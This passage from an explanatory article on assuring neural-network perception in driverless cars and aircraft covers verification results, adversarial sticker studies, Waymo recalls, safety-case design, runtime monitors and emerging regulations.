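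The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. In every near collision in the simulations, the aircraft following the advice flew at no more than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found near collisions at 882 and 964. The slowest other aircraft in the same-altitude simulations flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the backward search.

These failures are small unsafe regions in the space of starting situations, and random tests can miss them just as they can miss such regions in a network's input space. The failures don't show how often real flights would meet such situations, because even sampling over all speeds and directions doesn't resemble air traffic. Some of the near collisions may also be due more to the limits of a slow aircraft than to a fault in the networks. The networks belong to an early prototype, so the result is weak evidence about any system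 now in service.

The tail chase is still worrying because the system itself created the danger. Developers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by whether they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulation. A system can reduce that total and still steer a few aircraft into danger.

### Adding a camera

A camera image depends on the light, the road surface and everything else in view, so the vehicle's position and speed are not enough to calculate the network's next input. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat the network's output as the true value plus an error, which avoids modelling the image. If a car is 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane and the network reports 0.3, the error is 0.1. They record the errors on many runs, choose a limit that the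 errors rarely exceed, and calculate every position the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within that limit.

The set of reachable positions can grow with every step, because the vehicle may start from any position in the set and then another error can occur. If the limit on these errors is too loose, the set soon becomes so large that it includes a crash, even if the vehicle is safe. Geng and colleagues therefore use different limits for different states because, for example, a camera may blur at high speed. On a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors, their method produced much smaller sets than an earlier method that varied the limit over time.

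The result holds only with a stated confidence, and high confidence requires a lot of data. The simplest approach divides the permitted risk among the steps. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, each step may exceed its error limit with a probability of only 0.05%. That requires at least 1,999 recorded runs, and with exactly 1,999, each step's limit is the largest error recorded at that step. Lowering that probability to one in a billion would require about a billion runs, so this method has the same limitation as ordinary testing. If inputs fall in a pocket less often than the permitted risk, the error there can be any size without violating the guarantee.

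### One degree of steering for two seconds

Ghalan and colleagues worked out how large an error a steering network can make before the car leaves its lane. If the steering is off by a small angle $\Delta\delta$ for $T$ seconds, the car drifts sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2\,T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta,$$

where $v$ is its speed and $L$ is the distance between its axles. The simulated car drove at 20 mph in a lane 3.5 metres wide and had 0.668 metres to spare on each side. It would use up this space if it steered 0.84 degrees off for 1.85 seconds, or about nine outputs of the network in a row.

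The drift grows with the square of time, so a single wrong output causes much less drift than a lasting error. An error of 0.84 degrees for one output (0.2 seconds) moves the car 8 millimetres sideways and turns it half a degree off course, which later outputs can correct. Ghalan and colleagues at first judged each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. They then used the average steering shift along the whole road, divided by the 0.84-degree tolerance.

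They trained two networks for a simulated highway and two for an arterial, a main city road with tighter bends. On each road, one network learned only from clear images and the other from clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. They drove every network under all four conditions, for three laps each. They then used bound propagation to calculate the steering shift for blends of every strength between clear and degraded images.

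On the highway, the calculation agreed with the driving in all six cases with a disturbance. However, the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds to fit the laps on that road, so the agreement is weak evidence. They kept the same value for the arterial, where the calculation agreed with the driving in four of six cases:

| Trained on | Condition | Driving at full strength | Calculated shift, as a multiple of the tolerance |
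|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | Fog | Left the lane | 0.69 at full strength, 1.01 at 41% |
| Clear images | Low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 at full strength, 1.87 at 60% |
| Clear images | Night | Left the lane | Up to about 13 |
| All four conditions | Fog | Stayed in the lane | 1.18 if the strength varies along the road |
| All four conditions | Night | Stayed in the lane | 1.21 if the strength varies along the road |
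| All four conditions | Low sun | Stayed in the lane, just | Within the tolerance |

For the network trained on clear images, the calculated shift in both fog and low sun exceeds the tolerance only at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues say that these peaks explain why the car left its lane, but the failed laps were at full strength, so an ordinary driving test would have caught both problems. The calculation may not match the laps because it averages over the whole road, so a long error to the left in one bend can cancel an error to the right in another, even though the car leaves its lane in both. The mismatch may also arise because, once the car drifts, the network receives images from positions that the calculation did not include.

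The fog peak of 1.01 is also too close to the limit to be strong evidence. Using 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a surprised driver takes to react, would not have changed the highway results, but the arterial peaks would be 0.66 for fog and 1.23 for low sun, so the network would pass in fog. It is also unclear whether real fog ever looks like a 41% blend. The researchers tried a standard fog formula that produced fairly realistic images, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog.

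For the network trained on all four conditions, the calculation predicted failures in fog and at night that no lap has confirmed. They occur only if the strength of the fog or darkness changes from one camera position to the next in a pattern that keeps pushing the steering the same way. The simulator can't vary a condition like that along a road. Real fog can be patchy, but to cause these failures it would have to follow a very particular pattern over 133 positions.

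### Stickers on signs and roads

Physical attacks on commercial systems test more directly whether errors found in the laboratory carry over to products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car's camera system in real driving. That year, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that a few small stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the wrong lane.

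Such demonstrations usually involved only one car model. Wang and colleagues tested four. For each sign, they made six stickers from three published attacks and two public networks, then drove the cars past the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker had any effect. Both made the same car miss a stop sign on all three runs. None of the attacks stopped that car from recognising a speed-limit sign.

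The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other networks. But laboratory results can also understate the risk. One of the two successful attacks fooled this car every time, although its method had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. Errors from public networks can therefore occur in a product, but a tester can't predict which product from the published success rates.

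### How a car's memory hides errors or keeps them

Cars combine the results from several frames, partly to filter out brief mistakes. Suppose that a network misreads 1% of frames and that the car acts on a reading only when at least three of the last five frames agree on it. If the mistakes are independent, the car acts on a wrong reading only about once in 100,000 frames. If they come in runs of 20 frames, the car acts on a wrong reading about 1% of the time, the same as without the filter, because the filter only delays each run slightly.

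Filtering therefore works well against thin pockets, which the image is likely to leave as the car moves. It works less well against stickers or steady low sun, which can affect every frame, or when the car is stationary and its camera records nearly the same image repeatedly. Filtering also delays the car's reaction to a pedestrian by two frames. At 10 frames a second and 30 mph, the car travels another 2.7 metres in that time.

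Many tracking programs keep an object in memory for up to about three seconds after the network stops detecting it. Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep signs in memory much longer. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

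This makes it harder to hide a sign. If the car has 20 separate chances to recognise a stop sign and a sticker prevents recognition 90% of the time, the sticker succeeds on all 20 only 12% of the time:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

Because the system remembers signs it has detected, an attacker faking a sign needs to fool the network only once, while an attacker hiding a real sign must fool it in every frame. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of working on each try and the tries are independent, it has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. Frames in a real approach are not independent, because a sticker that works in one will often work in the next, but faking a sign is still easier than hiding one. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker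 knew the network.

They suggest that the memory is a major reason why so few attacks worked on the commercial cars. It can't be the only reason, because the one model without this memory resisted all six stickers it faced, while the model that missed the stop sign has it. With only four models, it is hard to tell how much the memory contributed.

With such a memory, a car can miss a real sign in many frames and still obey it. But a false sign can also stay in memory after the image has left the unsafe pocket. The car can't remember pedestrians this way because they move. If the network misses a pedestrian for longer than the short tracking memory lasts, the car may treat the road as clear.

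### Waymo's recalls

When a manufacturer in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has to file a report with the regulator, NHTSA. Four of Waymo's filings describe failures that earlier testing had not prevented:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the system detected | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility poles, June 2024 | 672 | The pole, but with a low "damage score" | Hit it while pulling over |
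| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | The stopped bus | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too soon |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | The water | Slowed, but did not stop |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Sometimes not the construction zone | Drove in at speed |

The pole collision happened at low speed in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, with no passengers in the car. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision required four conditions at once: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge marked around it on the map, the perception system gave it a low damage score, it was in the car's intended path, and no other object that the car would avoid was nearby. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 combinations, so a car could pass tests of the other 15 and still hit a pole.

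*the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, which the filing does not answer. If the system gave nearly all wooden poles a low score, the error was broad, and a test with a few poles could have found it. If it gave a low score only to this pole from this angle, the failure could be a small unsafe region. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added hard edges around them to its maps. The map change should help in either case because it doesn't rely on the damage score.

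The school-bus failures came after the cars had recognised the bus. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Earlier releases had also programmed cars not to hold up priority vehicles, but without causing this problem, so the miles driven with them provided little evidence about how the new release would behave.

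After media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 into a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, but the problem continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026.

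In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Nobody has publicly established whether the update was incomplete or the later incidents had another cause.

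In the flooded-road case, as in the school-bus cases, the car noticed the hazard but made the wrong decision. The construction-zone recall is the only one of the four in which Waymo cites a recognition failure as a possible cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

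A tiny unsafe region is unlikely to explain thirteen such incidents on three days. The cars' cameras would have captured the signs and cones from many distances and angles, and a failure that disappears when the camera moves slightly would not have affected so many cars. A broad weakness in recognising construction zones, or in deciding what to do about them, is more likely.

None of the four filings shows that a small unsafe region in a network's input space caused a failure. To establish that, investigators would need the recorded sensor data and the network that was running at the time. They could then run the network on slightly altered copies of the recorded images and measure how much change it takes for the error to disappear. Recall filings are also unlikely to reveal such regions. A manufacturer files a recall when it identifies a defect, usually from behaviour that engineers can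 describe and often from several similar incidents. An error that lasts for a few frames may be recorded only in the company's own logs.

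## What should a safety case require beyond tests?

Passing tests puts an upper limit on a network's estimated average failure rate, and a proof covers only the inputs that someone chose to include. Neither shows that a network reading camera images has no small unsafe regions in its inputs. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, should therefore assume that such regions exist and show that the vehicle is safe enough despite them.

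A safety case splits one broad claim into narrower ones until engineers can support each with evidence. Every step also rests on assumptions. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) point out that a guarantee proved for a model of a system carries over to the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems. The papers rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks, and many were vague about sensors.

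### An argument for a pedestrian detector

Take a small driverless car that drives at up to 30 mph on mapped city streets, in daylight and dry weather. A network finds pedestrians in the camera images. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, provides a second channel, and a short conventional program can override the driving software and brake. The top claim is that the car hits pedestrians it could have avoided less often than some stated rate. It could rest on six narrower claims:

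| Claim | Evidence | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only in the stated conditions | Map limits, weather data, driving logs | Fog arrives and nothing on the car detects it |
| The camera network finds nearly all pedestrians | Random tests in those conditions | The test images differ from what the car meets |
| Its misses end early enough for the car to stop | Recorded approaches to pedestrians | A miss persists, for example in low sun |
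| The lidar finds pedestrians that the camera misses | Tests of both sensors on the same scenes | Both fail for the same reason |
| The override stops the car in time | A proof about the braking program, and brake tests | The road is more slippery than the proof assumes |
| The evidence applies to the current software | New tests after each update | An update changes something nobody retested |

None of the claims in the table requires the network to be free of pockets. The third claim covers pockets that the image moves out of as the car moves, and the fourth covers pockets that the image stays in for longer.

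To turn the third claim into a requirement for the network, engineers can start from the stopping distance. A car with speed $v$, a delay of $t$ before braking and a deceleration of $a$ needs

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 30 mph, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 17 metres to stop. If a pedestrian standing in the lane is visible from 40 metres away, the car has 23 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to detect them. At 10 frames a second, the network processes about 17 frames in that time. It can miss the pedestrian in most of those frames without causing a collision, but not in all of them. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure the risk of missing every frame, because it counts ten scattered misses the same as ten in a row.

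*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes such links as contracts, under which the network must reach a stated level of performance if its inputs meet stated assumptions. Here the contract would assume a clear view from 40 metres, so it would not cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The system, a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, combines radar, a camera, a detection network and an anomaly detector. Its operational design domain is deliberately tiny, but the safety case is one of the few of its kind that outsiders can inspect in full. It follows AMLAS, a method that requires an argument and evidence for each stage of a network's development, from the safety requirements to deployment.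 *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on the period before deployment and offering few tools to manage the evidence.

### How much does a second sensor help?

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss one pedestrian in 100 million. But if 5% of the failures have a cause that affects both sensors, they both miss about one in 200,000, which is 500 times as many. For a car that meets a pedestrian in its path once in 100 hours of driving, that means one joint miss in 20 million hours instead of one in 10 billion.

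Nearly all the remaining joint misses come from the common causes, so making the other failures ten times rarer would hardly change the total. Engineers gain more by looking for what the two channels share. For example, heavy rain weakens both sensors. A loose mount or a wrong clock can misalign them, and the program that merges their results can discard a correct detection. If the lidar channel also uses a network, people in wheelchairs may be missing from both sets of training data.

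A different type of sensor, such as lidar, helps most against failures like a small unsafe region in the camera network's inputs, because a slight change in pixel values does not affect the laser pulses. A second camera network is a much weaker backup, since networks trained on the same task often share errors.

Engineers can test how many failures the sensors share. By the rule of three, if the lidar works in all of 60 cases in which the camera fails, they can be 95% confident that it shares fewer than 5% of the camera's failures. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000, collecting those 60 cases takes about 600,000 pedestrians. If the sensors were independent, the lidar would share only one in 10,000 of the camera's failures, and supporting that figure would take 30,000 camera failures and about 300 million pedestrians. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates therefore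 relies on a much lower combined rate than its tests are likely to support.

The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses only those that both miss, but it also brakes for false alarms from either one. With one false alarm in 10,000 frames from each sensor, a car that processes 10 frames a second would brake unnecessarily about every eight minutes. If it brakes only when both sensors report a pedestrian, false alarms nearly disappear, but it misses every pedestrian that either sensor misses, or about one in 5,000. Requiring several detections in a row reduces brief false alarms but uses up some of the 1.7 seconds.

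### A monitor and a simpler controller

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an older design called Simplex. A learned controller drives the vehicle while a monitor checks whether it is about to break a safety limit. If it is, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over.

For the car, the limit could be the stopping distance. The monitor compares it with the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and brakes when the gap becomes too small. This check uses only a few numbers, so a proof can cover every speed and distance in the allowed range.

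But if the monitor gets the distance from the camera network and the network has missed the pedestrian, the monitor calculates as if the road were empty and does nothing. Such a monitor can correct a bad decision about an object that the car has detected, which would have been relevant to several of Waymo's recalls. To protect against small regions of inputs where the network misses an object, it needs its own measurement, such as one from a lidar system that treats anything solid in the lane as an obstacle, whatever it is.

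This simple rule can cause false stops because spray, exhaust fumes and plastic bags also reflect laser pulses. A developer may add a neural network to filter out these reflections, but that network can also have small unsafe regions in its inputs.

Other monitors are neural networks from the start. The anomaly detector in the SMIRK system is meant to flag images unlike those used for training. This makes sense for snow or an unfamiliar road, but an image in a small unsafe region may be almost identical to an ordinary one, so the detector may not flag it. An attacker can also search for an image that fools both networks at once. Adaptive attacks on published defences have often succeeded in this way.

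False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. At 10 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of frames raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To keep false alarms to one an hour, it must flag no more than one ordinary frame in 36,000, and at that setting it will also miss more real errors.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor called FAME can serve as a safety mechanism under the car industry's main safety standard. The safety case would state what share of the network's failures the monitor detects and how the car then reaches a safe state. That share is the weak point, because engineers can measure it only on failures they have found or created. A monitor could detect 99% of injected faults and still miss most of the small unsafe regions if the injected faults are cruder than the natural ones. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering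 Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an experiment with a robot arm for catching space debris, in which monitors detected faults the researchers had injected. The tests on hardware also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

If a network must be part of the monitor, it should ideally take a few numbers as input instead of an image, so that a verifier can check its whole input range. Zheng and colleagues also want perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, along with an estimate of its uncertainty. The car can then slow down before identifying what is ahead, but this doesn't help when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

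The fallback has to be safe as well. Stopping is usually reasonable on a city street, but not on a level crossing. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. After a failure such as a lost signal, it has to retrace its path and land without hitting the walls, so even its fallback needs working sensors.

### Putting a statistical bound into a proof

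A proof about the vehicle can use a statistical limit on the network's error in place of the network. Geng and colleagues do this to calculate every state the vehicle can reach. They set the limits with conformal prediction, which uses recorded errors and doesn't assume a particular distribution. They divide the possible states into regions, find the largest error of each recorded run in each region, and split the permitted risk among the regions. A total risk of 5% split over seven regions gives each about 0.7%, which is the highest probability that a new run will exceed the limit in that region.

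The method assumes that the recorded runs and the future ones come from the same distribution. If 1,500 recorded runs pass through a region with a permitted risk of 0.7%, the method takes each run's worst error and sets the limit at the tenth-largest. The nine larger errors do not affect the proof, even if an unsafe pocket caused them.

Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from an image. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from an earlier method, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. In the test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2% of the time, against a target of 95%.

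The researchers had trained the network on images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in all the recorded runs. The limits still held because the runs used to set them had the same blur as the runs used to test them. A kind of blur that appears only after deployment would void the guarantee. Changing the controller could also void it, because the vehicle would visit different states. For regions that no recorded run visited, the method uses the limit of a neighbouring region.

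Missed pedestrians don't fit this scheme well. An error in lane position can be measured in centimetres, but a network that misses a pedestrian 20 metres away reports an empty road, and no finite limit covers that error. Engineers could instead record the distance at which the network first detects each pedestrian. If it detects all of 1,999 pedestrians while the car is still more than 17 metres away, the chance that it detects the next one too late is at most one in 2,000, provided that the next approach comes from the same distribution. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 9,999 approaches with no late detections. This is still ordinary testing, but it measures whether the network detects pedestrians early enough for the car to brake.

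### Slower cars, and a new case after each update

Narrowing the operational design domain removes whole classes of images, such as those with snow, but not the small unsafe regions among the images that remain. Lowering the speed limit helps more with those regions, because it gives the network more chances to detect the pedestrian. At 15 mph the same car needs only about 5 metres to stop, so it can use 35 of the 40 metres for detection. The car takes more than five seconds to cover that distance, and the camera captures about 50 frames instead of 17. The error has to last about three times as long to cause a collision, and a collision at the lower speed is less likely to kill the pedestrian.

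The restriction works only if the car can detect when conditions fall outside it. If the camera network also detects fog, the evidence for the first two claims in the table depends on the same component. A separate visibility sensor or weather data from outside the car makes the two claims more independent.

After deployment, disagreements between the sensors provide much more evidence than crashes. Suppose a fleet passes a million pedestrians a day and the camera misses one in 10,000. The camera then misses about 100 pedestrians a day, and the lidar should detect nearly all of them. Engineers can collect the 60 failures needed for the 5% bound in less than a day. They also have to look for pedestrians that both sensors missed, since those cause no disagreement. One way is to start from a later frame where the pedestrian is obvious, and work back to find when each sensor first detected them.

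After the camera network is retrained, much of this evidence must be gathered again. The miss rate, the share of common failures and the error limits apply only to the old network. A proof about the braking program still holds if nobody has changed that program or its inputs, so a small verified fallback also makes updates easier to assess.

For the retrained network, engineers can replay recorded drives and look for pedestrians that the old version found and the new one misses. If there are none among three million independent examples, they can be 95% confident that the new version misses fewer than one in a million of the pedestrians the old one found. But a replay can't show where the new software would have steered, and different steering produces different images, so engineers also have to repeat the closed-loop tests, in simulation and on the road. The same applies to changes outside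 perception. Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, followed an update to its prediction software.

### What the rules ask for now

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), deals with faults in electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues discussed the standard with Swedish car engineers and concluded that it largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. For example, engineers can learn little about millions of trained weights by inspecting source code. The paper recommended putting the network inside a "safety cage", a design like the monitor and fallback above.

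A small unsafe region in a network's inputs falls under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers harm from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. Such a region isn't a fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because the computer runs the network exactly as its developers intended. ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazard is left.

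ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. As a publicly available specification, it ranks below a full international standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), its process starts with a safety argument and safety requirements, then covers managing data and developing the model. It recommends deriving the requirements partly from a definition of the input space and from weaknesses found in operation. UL 4600, an American standard (third edition, 2023), focuses on the safety case itself. It lists topics the case must address and calls for measurements in service that would reveal a false claim, but it doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance.

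Aviation regulators have moved more slowly. In its guidance on "learning assurance", the European regulator, EASA, asks developers to show that their data cover the intended conditions and that the network generalises beyond its training examples. EASA proposed more detailed rules in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Its first version covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

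For driverless cars, the most important change is a set of identical requirements that the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted under two agreements on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. The rules under the 1958 agreement are not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted after that period, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

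Under the new global rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers will have to present a safety case, run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, record safety data and report on performance in service. Japan's representative said the drafts rely on these elements more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, though Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that there is no single performance figure to meet.

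Much therefore depends on how national authorities judge the arguments they receive. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance meant to help them was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revision due in September. A follow-up group plans to meet for the first time in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, and its agenda includes the safety-case provisions and monitoring in service. China has also published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

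### How much evidence is enough?

People who want proofs argue that only a proof covers the inputs nobody tried, and that testing for very rare failures takes longer than any developer can wait. Zheng and colleagues want to concentrate proofs on parts whose correct behaviour engineers can define, such as the braking program, but they don't expect anyone to verify a large perception model as a whole. They argue that safety requirements concern objects and distances, while the network's inputs are pixels. A proof about pixels helps only if someone can connect it to a requirement for the vehicle.

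Others put more trust in fleet evidence and a sound development process, which is close to the approach of the UN rules. Driving records reflect every unsafe region as often as cars encounter it, along with hazards nobody thought to specify. Waymo's injury record over 271 million miles is strong evidence of this kind, and no proof about a perturbation ball could replace it. However, passengers and pedestrians must be exposed to the first cars before the record exists, and the record covers past software in past conditions.

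A large fleet of cars can drive far enough to compare its safety with that of human drivers, but no test fleet can run long enough to confirm a target as strict as aviation's. An aircraft that uses a neural network therefore needs a simple, verified component that keeps it safe when the network fails.

A different objection is that robustness to tiny pixel changes gets too much attention. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and the wind does that too, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Waymo's recalls support this argument to some extent, because all four concern hazards that anyone could describe.

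That is a good reason to spend most of the test budget on such situations, but a weak reason to ignore pockets, because a pocket would seldom show up in recall reports. Closeness to the decision boundary also makes networks sensitive to noise and image compression, which occur without an attacker. The precautions overlap too. A lidar that detects pedestrians the camera network misses is useful whether the cause is a pocket, glare or an unusual coat.

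The safety case needs a separate branch for deliberate attacks, because a fleet's record doesn't cover attacks that haven't started yet. Engineers need to run guided searches against the complete system, including its monitor and second sensor, and to test printed patterns in physical trials. They also need a way to reroute the cars quickly once someone finds a harmful sticker.
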